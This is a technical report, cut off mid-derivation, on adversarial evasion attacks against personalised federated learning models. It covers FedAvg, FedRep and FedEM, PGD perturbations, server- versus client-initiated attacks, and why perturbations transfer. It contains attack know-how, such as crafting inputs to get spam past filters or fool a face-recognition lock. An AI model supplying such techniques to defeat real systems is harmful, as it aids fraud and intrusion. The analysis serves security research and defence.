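# Server-initiated and client-initiated adversarial attacks on personalised federated models

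## What is a personalised federated model, and how can an altered input fool it?

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains on its own records and sends only its model changes to a central server, which combines them. In personalised federated learning, each client also adapts the combined model to its own data, so clients may run different models. To try to make one client's model misread an image, an attacker can compute a small alteration to the image using either the model the server distributes (a server-initiated attack) or the victim's own adapted model (a client-initiated attack).

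### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term federated learning and its standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind. A keyboard that predicts the next word learns best from what people type, but that text can include passwords.

The server holds the parameters of the global model, w. At the start of a round it picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them w. Each selected client k then runs stochastic gradient descent on its own data: it changes the parameters in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. After one or more passes over its data the client has its own version, w_k, which it returns. The server averages the versions and counts each client in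 proportion to its number of training examples, n_k. If every client takes part and n is the total number of examples, the new global model is

$$w \leftarrow \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

and the next round starts from there. The raw data never leaves the client. Every parameter of the model does, in both directions.

Averaging the parameters of neural networks does not always produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit recognisers that had started from different random values, and the result was bad. When both started from the same values and then trained on different data, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg always uses a shared starting point, since all clients begin each round from the same w.

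FedAvg minimises the average loss over all clients' examples, so its model can be good on average but serve a particular client badly. How badly depends on how the clients' data differ. *Similarity-Aware Personalized Federated Learning in Heterogeneous Environments* (2026) illustrates two cases with handwritten digits: clients may hold different proportions of each digit, or the same proportions in different handwriting. Li, Zhang and colleagues point out in *FedBN* (2021) that hospitals often fall under the second case, because they may treat a similar mix of cancers but have scanners that produce images with different contrast.

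A harder case arises when the same input calls for different answers from different clients. *Federated Multi-Task Learning under a Mixture of Distributions* (Marfoq et al., 2021) gives the example of the words "I love eating", where the right next word depends on who is typing, so no single model can be right for everyone. The paper also proves that if the clients' inputs look alike but their labels may differ arbitrarily, other clients' data is no more useful to a client than unlabelled data. No federated algorithm can then reduce the number of examples that the client needs by more than a constant factor, however many others join. Every method of personalisation therefore has to assume that the clients have something in common, and the methods differ in what they assume that to be.

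### Four ways to personalise

The four families below differ clearly in what each client keeps to itself, which is what matters to an attacker. *Representation-Aligned Multi-Scale Personalization for Federated Learning* (2026) lists other variants, such as meta-learning and the clustering of clients into groups. In the formulas, v_i is the personalised model that client i runs and F_i is the loss on that client's data.

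The simplest is fine-tuning. The client takes the finished global model and goes on training it alone:

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - \eta \nabla F_i(v_i), \quad \text{starting from } v_i = w$$

Here η is the step size and ∇F_i is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) presents this as an add-on to almost any federated system, because it needs no extra communication. The clients share all the parameters while they train w, but each keeps its fine-tuned v_i on its own device. Fine-tuning can overfit to a small local dataset, and the results are mixed. When Marfoq and colleagues gave each client one extra pass over its own data, average accuracy rose from 78.2% to 82.3% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but fell from 46.7% to 40.0% on next-character prediction in Shakespeare.

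A second approach keeps the personal model close to the global one with a penalty. Li, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Ditto*, have each client solve

$$\min_{v_i} \; F_i(v_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert v_i - w^* \rVert^2$$

where w* is the best global model and λ sets the strength of the pull towards it. At λ = 0 the client simply trains alone, and as λ grows without limit v_i becomes the global model. Each device therefore carries two models. In every round it trains a copy of w in the ordinary FedAvg way and sends back the change, and it separately takes a few steps on v_i, each of which includes the pull λ(v_i − w). Only the change to w leaves the device. A client could instead wait for the finished w and fit v_i afterwards, but Li and colleagues found that the alternating scheme tended to reach better solutions, particularly when malicious clients had corrupted w.

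The third family shares only some of the layers. With φ for the shared layers and h_i for the client's private final layers, or head, the model is

$$v_i(x) = h_i(\phi(x))$$

*Federated Learning with Personalization Layers* (Arivazhagan, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) proposed the original version, FedPer. Each client sends its lower layers to the server for averaging and keeps the final classifier, and optionally a few blocks of layers before it, private. *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning* (Collins, Hassani and colleagues, 2021) proposed FedRep, which divides the network in the same way. FedPer updates both parts together, whereas a FedRep client first takes many steps on its head with φ held fixed, then updates φ with the head held fixed, and sends only φ.

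Collins and colleagues use a linear example to show why the division can help. Suppose each client's true rule applies the same projection to the input, followed by a set of weights specific to that client. The best single model for all clients then uses the average of those weights, and its error grows as the clients differ more. A model with a shared projection and a private head for each client can fit every client exactly.

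FedBN, by Li and colleagues, divides the model differently. Each client keeps its own batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network to a standard range, and the server averages everything else, including the final classifier. A hospital with unusually dark scans thus keeps its own rescaling and shares the rest. The term "global model" therefore means different things in different methods. In FedPer and FedRep, the server never holds a complete classifier, only the layers that turn an image into a list of features, whereas in FedBN it has the classifier but not the clients' normalisation parameters.

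In the last family the clients share several complete models and each client mixes them in its own proportions. Marfoq and colleagues call their algorithm FedEM, and a client's model under it is

$$v_i(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \pi_{i,m}\, h_m(x)$$

The h_m are M shared component models, and the weights π_{i,m} are the client's own and add up to one. The client mixes the components' predictions, not their parameters. In each round, it estimates for each of its examples the probability that it belongs to each component, then averages these probabilities over its examples to get its new weights. It then trains each component, counting each example in proportion to its probability of belonging to that component, and returns the components to the server but keeps the weights. This takes roughly M times the computation and communication of FedAvg, though M = 3 was enough to reach 84.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10,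 above both FedAvg and fine-tuning. With M = 3, two clients' models differ only in their three weights once training has ended.

### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

An adversarial example is an input that looks almost the same as a natural one and that a model nevertheless classifies wrongly. Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, mention a slightly altered stop sign that a classifier takes for a speed-limit sign, and an email that a spammer has worded to slip past another user's filter. The alteration, or perturbation, has to stay small, or a person would notice it. Researchers make "small" precise with a perturbation budget ε, and require that the perturbation δ satisfy

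$$\lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \epsilon$$

The norm p determines how the budget ε limits the perturbation. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε, though all of them may change by that much. The ℓ2 norm limits the ordinary geometric length of the whole perturbation, so the attacker may change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. A budget in one norm is therefore not comparable with the same number in the other.

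To find a damaging perturbation within the budget, most studies use projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a standard test. For an original image x with correct label y, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

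where θ stands for the parameters of the model under attack, L for its loss, α for the step size and Π_ε for the projection back into the budget around x.

At each step, the attacker feeds the current image to the model, computes the loss against the correct label, and finds the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels. PGD keeps the model's parameters fixed and changes the image to raise the loss, whereas training keeps the data fixed and changes the parameters to lower it. The attacker uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so every pixel value moves up or down by exactly α, or stays the same where the gradient is zero. If the new image is outside the budget, the attacker projects it back, either by capping each pixel's change at ε for an ℓ∞ budget or by shrinking the whole perturbation until its length is ε for an ℓ2 budget. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness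 in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the attacker must also keep the pixels within the range of a valid image. The attacker then computes a new gradient at the updated image and repeats the process.

Kim and colleagues use ten steps, α = 0.01 and an ℓ2 budget of 4.5. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so a step that changes each number by 0.01 has a length of 0.01 × √3072, or about 0.55. If all the steps pointed the same way, the perturbation would be about 4.4 long after eight steps and about 5.0 after nine, when the projection would shrink it by a tenth to fit the budget.

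PGD may not find the worst possible perturbation. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This is good evidence for using PGD as a benchmark, but the conjecture is unproven. Success is usually measured by accuracy under attack, the share of perturbed inputs that the model still classifies correctly. A stronger attack than PGD could only lower that figure.

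### Access and transfer

An attacker needs the model's parameters to compute the gradient in the formula. A white-box attacker has both the parameters and the model's structure, a grey-box attacker has part of this information, and a black-box attacker has none of the parameters. Kim and colleagues observe that under plain FedAvg any client, including a dishonest one, has white-box access to every other client's model because all clients run the same w, and that personalisation with FedEM reduces this to grey-box access.

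An attacker without access to the victim's model can still run PGD on another model, perhaps a substitute trained for the purpose, and give the resulting image to the victim. The model that supplies the gradients is called the source model, and the victim's is the target model. A perturbation computed on the source model transfers if it fools the target model. Transferred attacks are usually weaker than attacks computed on the target model itself. Mądry and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on perturbed images to make them resistant. Their best network classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest white-box attack they tried and more than 64% under black-box and transfer attacks.

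A client-initiated attack uses the same model as source and target, so it needs no transfer. A server-initiated attack works only to the extent that perturbations transfer from w to v_i. A third kind, the peer attack, uses another client's personalised model as the source. Kim and colleagues call this an internal evasion attack.

### Evasion and poisoning

All of these are evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters an input at the time of use without changing the model. Poisoning attacks damage the model itself during training. In their work on Ditto, Li and colleagues test three kinds of poisoning, in which a corrupted client trains on wrong labels, sends the server random parameters, or scales up a malicious update until it dominates the average.

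Poisoning and evasion attacks call for different defences. A server can look for poisoning in the updates it receives, and several aggregation rules discard suspicious updates or reduce their influence. An evasion attack leaves no trace in those updates because, as Kim and colleagues point out, a participant can train honestly and compute the perturbation afterwards on its own machine. Backdoor attacks belong partly to both categories, since the attacker plants a weakness during training and triggers it later with a chosen input.

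"Robust" can mean resistant to poisoning attacks or to perturbed inputs. Li and colleagues report that Ditto improved test accuracy by about six percentage points on average over the strongest robust baseline, but that comparison included only poisoning attacks. It does not show how accurate Ditto's personalised models would be on perturbed images.

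## What does each attacker know, and what else must it be able to do?

Server-initiated and client-initiated attacks pose the same optimisation problem with a different model in it. For a source model s, an image x with correct label y and a budget ε, the attacker looks for the perturbation

$$\delta_s = \arg\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \epsilon} L(s, x+\delta, y)$$

which raises the loss of s as far as the budget allows. A server-initiated attack sets s = w, the global model. A client-initiated attack sets s = v_i, the model that the victim runs. A peer attack sets s = v_j, where j is some other client. In practice the attacker runs PGD on s and gets an approximate solution.

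Whatever the source, the test takes place on the victim's model. Over a set T of test images, accuracy under attack is

$$A_i(s) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{(x,y) \in T} \mathbf{1}\big[v_i(x+\delta_s) = y\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if v_i still gives the correct label and as 0 if not. A fair comparison keeps T, the norm and ε the same and changes only s.

The formulas describe untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model predicts any wrong label. Kim and colleagues study only this kind. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label would instead lower the loss for that label.

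A client-initiated attack uses PGD to search for the perturbation that maximises the loss of v_i within a given budget. If PGD finds that maximum, no perturbation computed from w or v_j within the same budget can produce a higher loss. Even then, the client-initiated attack is not guaranteed to cause the most errors, because the usual loss depends only on the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. Suppose there are three classes, and one perturbation leaves 40% on the correct class and 45% on another, so the model gets the image wrong. A different perturbation might leave 36% on the correct class and 32% on each of the others. The loss would be higher, but the model would still classify the image correctly.

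### Who can run each attack

The attack names refer to the model that supplies the gradients, and anyone who has that model can do the computation. Under fine-tuning and Ditto, the server sends the complete w to every participating client, so any of them can run a server-initiated attack on any other. *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies* (Enthoven and Al-Ars, 2020) lists adversarial examples as an attack by clients, who can work on their copy of the model with virtually no restrictions.

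*Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues, 2022) lists what each side has in a standard federation. A client has the averaged model, its locally trained model and its own data. The server has the averaged model after every round, the models or gradients that clients send, the identities of the clients in each round and the labels in each client's data. Neither list includes a personalised model that another client does not share.

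In some systems, though, the client sends v_i to the server. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studies FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that penalises each client's local training for moving away from w. The victim runs its locally trained model, and FedProx clients send that same model to the server for averaging. A server that keeps the individual uploads therefore has v_i and can run a client-initiated attack.

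The word "client" also covers two attackers with very different access, one of whom can read the victim's own model. Qi, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lorica* that personalised models sit on phones and other devices that often protect stored parameters poorly. An intruder may therefore be able to copy them. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (2023) considers compromised clients that search their own device's memory for the model while it is making predictions. A trusted execution environment, the paper's remedy, is a sealed-off area of the processor that other software on the device cannot read.

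Personalisation makes the intruder's task harder than under plain FedAvg, since v_i is only in client i's memory. An attacker who reverse-engineers an app faces the same limit. A fresh download usually contains the model the company ships to everyone, which is enough for a server-initiated attack. To get v_i, the attacker needs the victim's copy of the app after it has adapted to the victim's data.

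The other attacker is a peer, a participant in the federation that Xiong and colleagues assume knows only the task, its own data and its own personalised model. The attack needs only one such peer, which may already have left the federation. Xiong and colleagues note that studies of poisoning, by contrast, often let the attacker control as many as 10% to 25% of all clients, which could mean more than 10 million people in a keyboard app with billions of users.

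Fan and Chen (2026), in *Towards Robust Personalized Federated Learning*, consider the same kind of peer across several methods of personalisation. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* assumes an attacker who uses less. Clients that appear benign train a substitute model on their own share of the training data and compute the perturbation from it. Besides v_j or a substitute, most peers also have all or part of w, which the server has sent them. They can use whichever source works best, or combine several.

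Researchers do not agree on what to call a peer's access to the victim's model. Xiong and colleagues call it black-box, since the victim's parameters may differ from the attacker's. Kim and colleagues call it grey-box under FedEM, and reserve "black-box" for outsiders and for clients that trained entirely alone. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues find the labels too general for federated learning and instead list what the attacker has. A list is more useful here because two "grey-box" attackers can lack very different parts of the victim's model.

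### What the server holds under each kind of personalisation

Under fine-tuning and Ditto, the server has a complete classifier, w, and can run PGD on it without further preparation. It lacks only the changes the client made in private. These changes grow with the length of fine-tuning, and under Ditto they shrink as λ rises.

Under FedPer and FedRep the server has only the shared layers φ, which give no label, so the loss L(w, x+δ, y) is undefined. The server has to attach a substitute head. It can collect a set P of labelled images, hold φ fixed and train a head g on top:

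$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_{g} \sum_{(x,y) \in P} L(g \circ \phi,\, x,\, y)$$

It then runs PGD on the combined model, ĝ∘φ. The gradients pass through ĝ before they reach φ, so the perturbation tends to change features that matter to ĝ. How well it works on the victim depends on how much the victim's head h_i relies on the same features. The server could also attack without a head by pushing φ(x+δ) as far from φ(x) as possible. That needs no labels, but a large change in the features may not move the image across a class boundary in h_i.

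In this case, a peer is better equipped than the server because it has both φ and a trained head. But it trained that head on its own data. If that data contains cats and dogs while the victim's contains lorries and ships, the peer's head will be a poor approximation of the victim's.

Keeping the head private does not protect a client from errors in the shared layers. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) provides some evidence of this from a poisoning attack. Four clients trained FedRep models on engine sensor data, and one planted a backdoor through the shared layers. Averaged over five runs, the trigger succeeded 63% of the time on the honest clients' models and 62% on the attacker's own. The rate for honest clients varied from 14% to 100% between runs, but they were not clearly safer than the attacker in any run. This is only indirect evidence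 about evasion attacks, which leave the shared layers unchanged, but it shows that private heads can pass on an error that arises in those layers.

With FedBN, the server can replace the missing normalisation layers with its own, fitted to whatever images it has. If the victim is a hospital with unusually dark scans, the substitute layers will rescale the signals wrongly, making the gradients less accurate.

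FedEM gives the server the most complete picture of the private model, since only the victim's mixing weights π_i are missing. The simplest substitute mixes the components equally:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} h_m(x)$$

With M = 3 components, the server is missing only two numbers, since the three weights add up to one. It could try a range of values and look for a perturbation that raises the loss for all of them. By comparison, a private head that maps 512 features to ten classes has 5,130 parameters. A peer under FedEM receives the same components as the server and also has its own weights, which are a good guess at the victim's weights if their data is similar.

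### What individual updates reveal

The server can use the updates that clients send to get closer to v_i. Local training in FedAvg is the same operation as fine-tuning, since both start from w and take gradient steps on the client's own loss. The model w_i that client i uploads is therefore already lightly personalised, and a server could run PGD on it instead of on w. Under Ditto, the client also trains its copy of w on the same data that shapes v_i. An attack computed from w_i would fall somewhere between a server-initiated and a client-initiated attack, and its strength would depend on how much further training v_i receives.

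Under FedEM, a server may be able to estimate the missing weights π_i by comparing the sizes of the client's updates to each component, because a component that fits few of the client's examples should change little in training.

Updates can also expose the client's data. Enthoven and Al-Ars describe Deep Leakage from Gradients, in which the server starts with an arbitrary image and adjusts it until its gradient matches the one the client sent. The method is reliable only when the client has few training examples, because larger sets require too much computation. Zhao, Pan and colleagues find that, in federated transfer learning, dividing the model into shared and private parts makes it more likely that the server can infer a client's private labels. Reconstructed images and labels would help the server train a substitute head that resembles the victim's.

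An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol, training the model as agreed, and studies what it receives. A malicious server also interferes with the protocol. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) notes that it can control what each client sees of the global model, and Enthoven and Al-Ars add that it can choose which clients take part and send selected ones a custom model. Running PGD on w or on an upload requires no interference. Such passive attacks leave no trace in the system, and Enthoven and Al-Ars observe that they are generally impossible to detect.

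Clients that don't check the parameters they receive have little protection against a malicious server. *No More Guessing* (2026), a paper on stealing training data, assumes that clients apply parameters unchecked, though the server cannot alter the model's architecture. Under the same assumption, a server could send one client parameters with a built-in weakness that would make its model easier to fool later. If the weakness survived personalisation, the attack would combine poisoning with evasion.

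Secure aggregation protects the individual updates. It is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any one of them. In the basic version, each pair of clients k < j agrees on a random mask r_kj. Client k adds it to its update and client j subtracts it, so with u_k for client k's weighted update the server receives

$$\tilde{u}_k = u_k + \sum_{j>k} r_{kj} - \sum_{j<k} r_{jk}$$

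Each masked update looks random by itself. When the server adds them up, every mask is added once and subtracted once, so only the sum of the true updates remains.

With secure aggregation, the server no longer has w_i to attack, so it cannot match gradients or infer labels for a particular client. It still has w, because it needs the sum to build the next global model, so secure aggregation does not prevent the basic form of a server-initiated attack. It also does not affect peers or intruders, who work with models on a device. A malicious server that controls all the other participants in a round can get around secure aggregation by subtracting their updates from the sum to obtain the victim's.

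Hiding w from the server would require stronger encryption. Enthoven and Al-Ars mention proposals under which the server never sees the trained model, which would push the server towards black-box attacks. In the cryptographic systems Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues consider, however, only the server can decrypt the clients' models. The effect on the server therefore depends on who holds the key. Clients need a readable model to make predictions, so any of them could still run the attack, alone or on the server's behalf.

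### Inputs, labels and delivery

To use a source model, an attacker also needs images to alter. Clients have their own, and in Kim and colleagues' test each attacker perturbs images from its own dataset and feeds them to the victim's model. The server in a normal federation has no data, so it must use public images or try to reconstruct private ones, and both may differ from the victim's usual images.

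PGD also needs the correct label, which a person can often supply by looking at the image. In Xiong and colleagues' set-up, the attacker starts from an image that its own model classifies correctly, so the model's prediction serves as the label. This works less well when clients disagree about the right answer, as in next-word prediction, because a change that makes the attacker's model wrong might make the victim's model right.

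Getting the victim's model to process the altered input is usually the hardest requirement, and access to the model does not help with it. Xiong and colleagues assume that the attacker spreads the altered inputs widely or sends them to the chosen victim, who then uses them. A spammer can do this easily, because anyone can send an email. A hospital's classifier receives scans from the hospital's own machines, so an attacker would have to break in between the scanner and the model. A keyboard that predicts the next word uses what the victim types as input, which an outsider can rarely control.

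What an attacker must be able to do also depends on the form of the input. PGD changes numbers by tiny amounts, which suits the pixels of an image file. A spammer has to find words that affect the filter in the same way as the changed numbers. Someone who alters a road sign needs a change that a camera still picks up from various distances and in different light. The experiments that feed perturbed image files straight into the victim's model leave out these difficulties.

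Enthoven and Al-Ars describe adversarial examples in general as of limited practical use, but say they can be very effective against face recognition that unlocks a device, where the attacker can present an input directly. The client-initiated attack is also limited because the attacker must be able both to read the victim's model and to give it an input. An intruder with full control of the victim's device could change the model's answer without altering any input. Stealing v_i and computing a perturbation therefore makes sense mainly for someone who can read the model once, or read but not modify it, and can later give it an input.

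When clients keep adapting their models to the inputs they receive, an altered input can also change the model, so an evasion attack can become a poisoning attack. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who sees only the global model and its own client. The attacker feeds perturbed inputs into that client's adaptation and relies on the server's averaging to spread the damage to other clients.

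### The attackers compared

| Attacker | Source model | Access | What else it needs | Realistic example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious server | w, with a substitute for any part that clients keep private | All shared parameters; individual updates unless secure aggregation hides them | Images and labels from outside the federation; a way to reach the victim | An employee of a spam-filter provider tests messages on the global filter and sends those that pass |
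| Malicious server | w, or an upload that it has isolated from the victim | As above, plus control over who takes part and what each client receives | As above; clients that do not check what they receive | A provider under an intruder's control sends one company a filter with a built-in weakness |
| Client using the global model | w, or the shared part with its own private layers or weights | The parameters that the server sends out; no individual updates from others | A way to reach the victim; it has its own images and labels | A spammer joins the federation to obtain the global filter |
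| Intruder with the victim's model | v_i | All the victim's parameters | A copy made after personalisation; suitable images; a way to reach the victim | A burglar copies the model from a face-recognition lock and prepares a pattern to wear in front of it |
| Peer | v_j | Its own complete model; none of the parameters that the victim keeps private | Data with classes similar to the victim's; a way to reach the victim | A spammer tests messages on its own personalised filter and sends them to other users |

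## Why does a perturbation made on one model fool another?

Most of the attackers in the table above compute their perturbation on a model other than the victim's, so they depend on transfer. A spam filter with only four inputs is enough to show how transfer works and why it loses strength. Suppose the global model and client i's personalised model have the weights

$$w = (2,\; 1,\; -1,\; 0.5), \qquad v_i = (2,\; -0.5,\; -1,\; 1)$$

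Each filter multiplies the four input values by its weights and adds up the results. It marks a message as spam if the score is positive. A spammer may change each value by at most ε = 0.2 and wants to push the score below zero. The best way to do this is to move every value by 0.2 against the sign of its weight:

$$\delta_w = (-0.2,\, -0.2,\, 0.2,\, -0.2), \qquad \delta_{v_i} = (-0.2,\, 0.2,\, 0.2,\, -0.2)$$

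The perturbation δ_w lowers w's own score by 0.9 but v_i's score by only 0.7. Three of its four changes lower v_i's score, by 0.8 in total, and the change to the second value raises it by 0.1. The perturbation computed from v_i has no such wasted change and lowers v_i's score by 0.9. For the message x = (0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8) the difference decides the outcome:

| | Score on w | Score on v_i |
|---|---|---|
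| Original message | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| After δ_w (server-initiated) | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| After δ_v (client-initiated) | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Each perturbation gets the message past the filter it was made on but not past the other. On v_i, spam with a score below 0.7 would get through with either perturbation. Spam with a score between 0.7 and 0.9 would get through only with the client-initiated one.

Transfer is also stronger from w to v_i than from v_i to w. δ_w lowers v_i's score by 0.7, while δ_v lowers w's by only 0.5. The second weight has opposite signs in the two models and is larger in magnitude in w, so a change in the wrong direction offsets more of the attack on w.

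Real inputs have thousands of values, so small changes to each can add up to a large change in a model's score. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that if a linear model has n weights of average size m, changing each value by ε can shift the score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs. The paper's linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on perturbed ones, with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The same arithmetic applies to transfer. If two models' weights are all about the same size and agree in sign at three quarters of the pixels, a perturbation computed from one has half its full effect on the other, which may still be enough to change the second model's prediction.

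### Gradient alignment

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many of them behave almost linearly over short distances, because designers choose components that make training easy. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used this approximation to derive a measure of transfer. Let g_w and g_v be the gradients of the two models' losses with respect to the input. For a small perturbation δ, the victim's loss rises by about δ·g_v. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best perturbation for w points along g_w and has length ε, so its effect on the victim is

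$$\Delta L_{v} \approx \epsilon\, \lVert g_v \rVert \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is the gradient alignment. At 1, the transferred perturbation is as good as one computed from v_i itself. At 0 it has no effect, and below 0 it makes the victim more confident in the right answer. The two filters above have a gradient alignment of 0.8, so under an ℓ2 budget a transferred perturbation would have 80% of the full effect. Under the ℓ∞ budget in the example, the figure was 0.7/0.9, or 78%.

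The formula also contains the length of the victim's gradient, which is the same whichever source model the attacker uses. A victim with a long gradient is easy to fool with any source. Demontis and colleagues found that penalising large weights more heavily in a digit classifier shortened its gradients and reduced its errors under attack. But for a given victim and image, only the alignment can explain why w is a better or worse source than a peer's model. Kim and colleagues measure alignment for federated clients on a reversed scale, where identical models score 0 and higher values mean less alignment.

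An attack can succeed even when alignment is far from perfect. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* that an attacker who needs only a fraction α of the maximum effect can get it from up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions, if the input has at least that many dimensions. For a fifth of the effect, that makes up to 25 directions. With two simple digit networks, they found an average of 44 perpendicular perturbations per image that fooled the source, about 25 of which also fooled the target. With two convolutional networks, the kind more common for images, the averages fell to 15 and 2, but random mixtures of the successful directions still fooled the target 63% of the time.

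### When the victim's own model is a poor source

An exact search for the perturbation that maximises v_i's loss would do at least as well as the transferred perturbation δ_w, since δ_w is among the candidates within the budget. A real optimiser may miss the maximum. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network on perturbed images and then attacked it with a single gradient step. The network misclassified 17.9% of the images when the step used its own gradients and 19.6% when the gradients came from an ordinary network. The gap is small, but an exact optimiser working on the network's own loss would have raised that loss at least as much as the transferred attack did.

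One explanation for such results is gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues describe defences that damage the gradients an attacker would follow to a model's decision boundary, where its answer changes from one class to another, but leave the boundary in roughly the same place. An undefended source model can still provide useful gradients, so the transferred attack does better.

More steps help only if the gradients keep leading to higher loss. When the loss has many small peaks, PGD can stop at a low one. Demontis and colleagues therefore ran their attack on nonlinear models from two starting points, the original input and a random example of the other class moved inside the budget. They also proposed measuring how much a source model's loss varies after retraining on a fresh sample of data. If it varies a lot, the peak the attacker finds may be absent from the target model's loss.

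This could favour server-initiated attacks. The global model is trained on many clients' data, while a personalised model may have overfitted a small local dataset and have a more irregular loss. Demontis and colleagues did not test federated models, so this is a conjecture. An attacker who has both models can avoid the problem by starting PGD on v_i from x + δ_w and keeping the image with the highest loss on v_i, which cannot be lower than the loss from the transferred perturbation. If an experiment finds that the client-initiated attack is weaker, the first thing to check is therefore how well its optimiser worked.

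### The distance between decision boundaries

Gradient alignment describes how the loss changes near the original image. Tramèr and colleagues also compared how far an attacker has to go before each model changes its answer. For a model f, an image x and a direction d of length one, the distance to the boundary is

$$N_d(f, x) = \min\{\, t > 0 : f(x + t\,d) \neq f(x) \,\}$$

and the inter-boundary distance between two models is

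$$I_d(f_1, f_2, x) = \lvert N_d(f_1, x) - N_d(f_2, x) \rvert$$

The direction can point towards the nearest test image of another class (the legitimate direction), an adversarial example computed from the first model (the adversarial direction), or a random input. The adversarial direction matters most for transfer.

In the spam example, δ_w has a Euclidean length of 0.4. Along its direction, w's classification changes at a distance of 0.31 and v_i's at 0.46, so the inter-boundary distance is about 0.15. The perturbation crosses w's boundary but stops before v_i's. If the spammer could change each value by 0.23 instead of 0.2, the perturbation would cross both.

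An attacker who wants a perturbation to transfer should therefore use the whole budget, even if a smaller change already fools the source model, as Demontis and colleagues also recommend. The extra distance needed can be small. Between the digit networks that Tramèr and colleagues tested, the average distance between decision boundaries in the adversarial direction was only 0.32, compared with a budget of 5.

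*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argues that similar boundaries cannot fully explain transfer, because similarity is symmetric and transfer is not. This objection applies less to the formula above than to similarity in general, because the direction in the formula depends on the source. In the example, replacing δ_w with δ_v raises the inter-boundary distance from 0.15 to 0.20. The paper instead considers perturbed images one at a time. An image transfers exactly when one of the target's boundaries separates it from the original. This is correct, but it nearly restates the definition of transfer and does not help an attacker choose a source.

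Another problem is that the absolute value does not show which boundary is closer. If the victim's boundary is closer, a perturbation that reaches the source's boundary has already crossed the victim's, so a large gap does not prevent transfer unless the victim's answer changes back further along. The average inter-boundary distance therefore measures how different two models are, and only indirectly how well attacks transfer. Kim and colleagues, who use both measures, describe the theoretical link between model differences and transfer as an open area of research.

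### Shared features

Models can have similar decision boundaries without sharing any parameters, because the data pushes them towards the same features. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a perturbation that uses no source model. They shifted images of 3s towards the average 7 and images of 7s towards the average 3, with an ℓ2 budget of 4. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a deep network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. Two clients that distinguish the same classes could share such a weakness even if they had never trained together. Federated training also gives clients a common starting point and, in many methods, common layers.

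The same paper also constructed a case in which transfer fails. It gave two central pixels in each image the same sign if the digit was a 7 and opposite signs if it was a 3. A linear model cannot use this cue, since neither pixel is informative without the other, but a quadratic model learned to rely on it. Before the change, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two models. Afterwards, small perturbations could still fool either model, but those that fooled one did not fool the other. A personalised model might similarly learn to rely on a local cue, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images, and an attacker with only w might not know to change it.

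Tramèr and colleagues add a thought experiment that helps in choosing whether to compute a perturbation from the global model w or from a peer's model. Suppose one client's model uses only the first of two input values, with weights (1, 0), and another's uses only the second, with weights (0, 1). A perturbation computed from the first model lowers the first value and doesn't change the second client's score. A model that uses both values, with weights (1, 1), produces the perturbation (−ε, −ε), which lowers both clients' scores by ε. If the global model retains the features in which individual clients specialise, it is a better source than a peer that specialises in different ones. The global model is less likely to have this advantage if a client learns its most important features only during personalisation.

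### What a closeness penalty guarantees

Some personalisation methods limit how far v_i can move from w, which makes it possible to bound how much strength a perturbation loses in transfer. The following derivation is original to this report. It gives a worst-case bound and does not predict how often an attack succeeds.

Let μ be the weight of the penalty, which Ditto's formula calls λ. FedProx uses a penalty of the same form, although, as Li and colleagues note, its aim is to train a single global model. Where training has converged, the gradient of the local loss plus the penalty is zero, so

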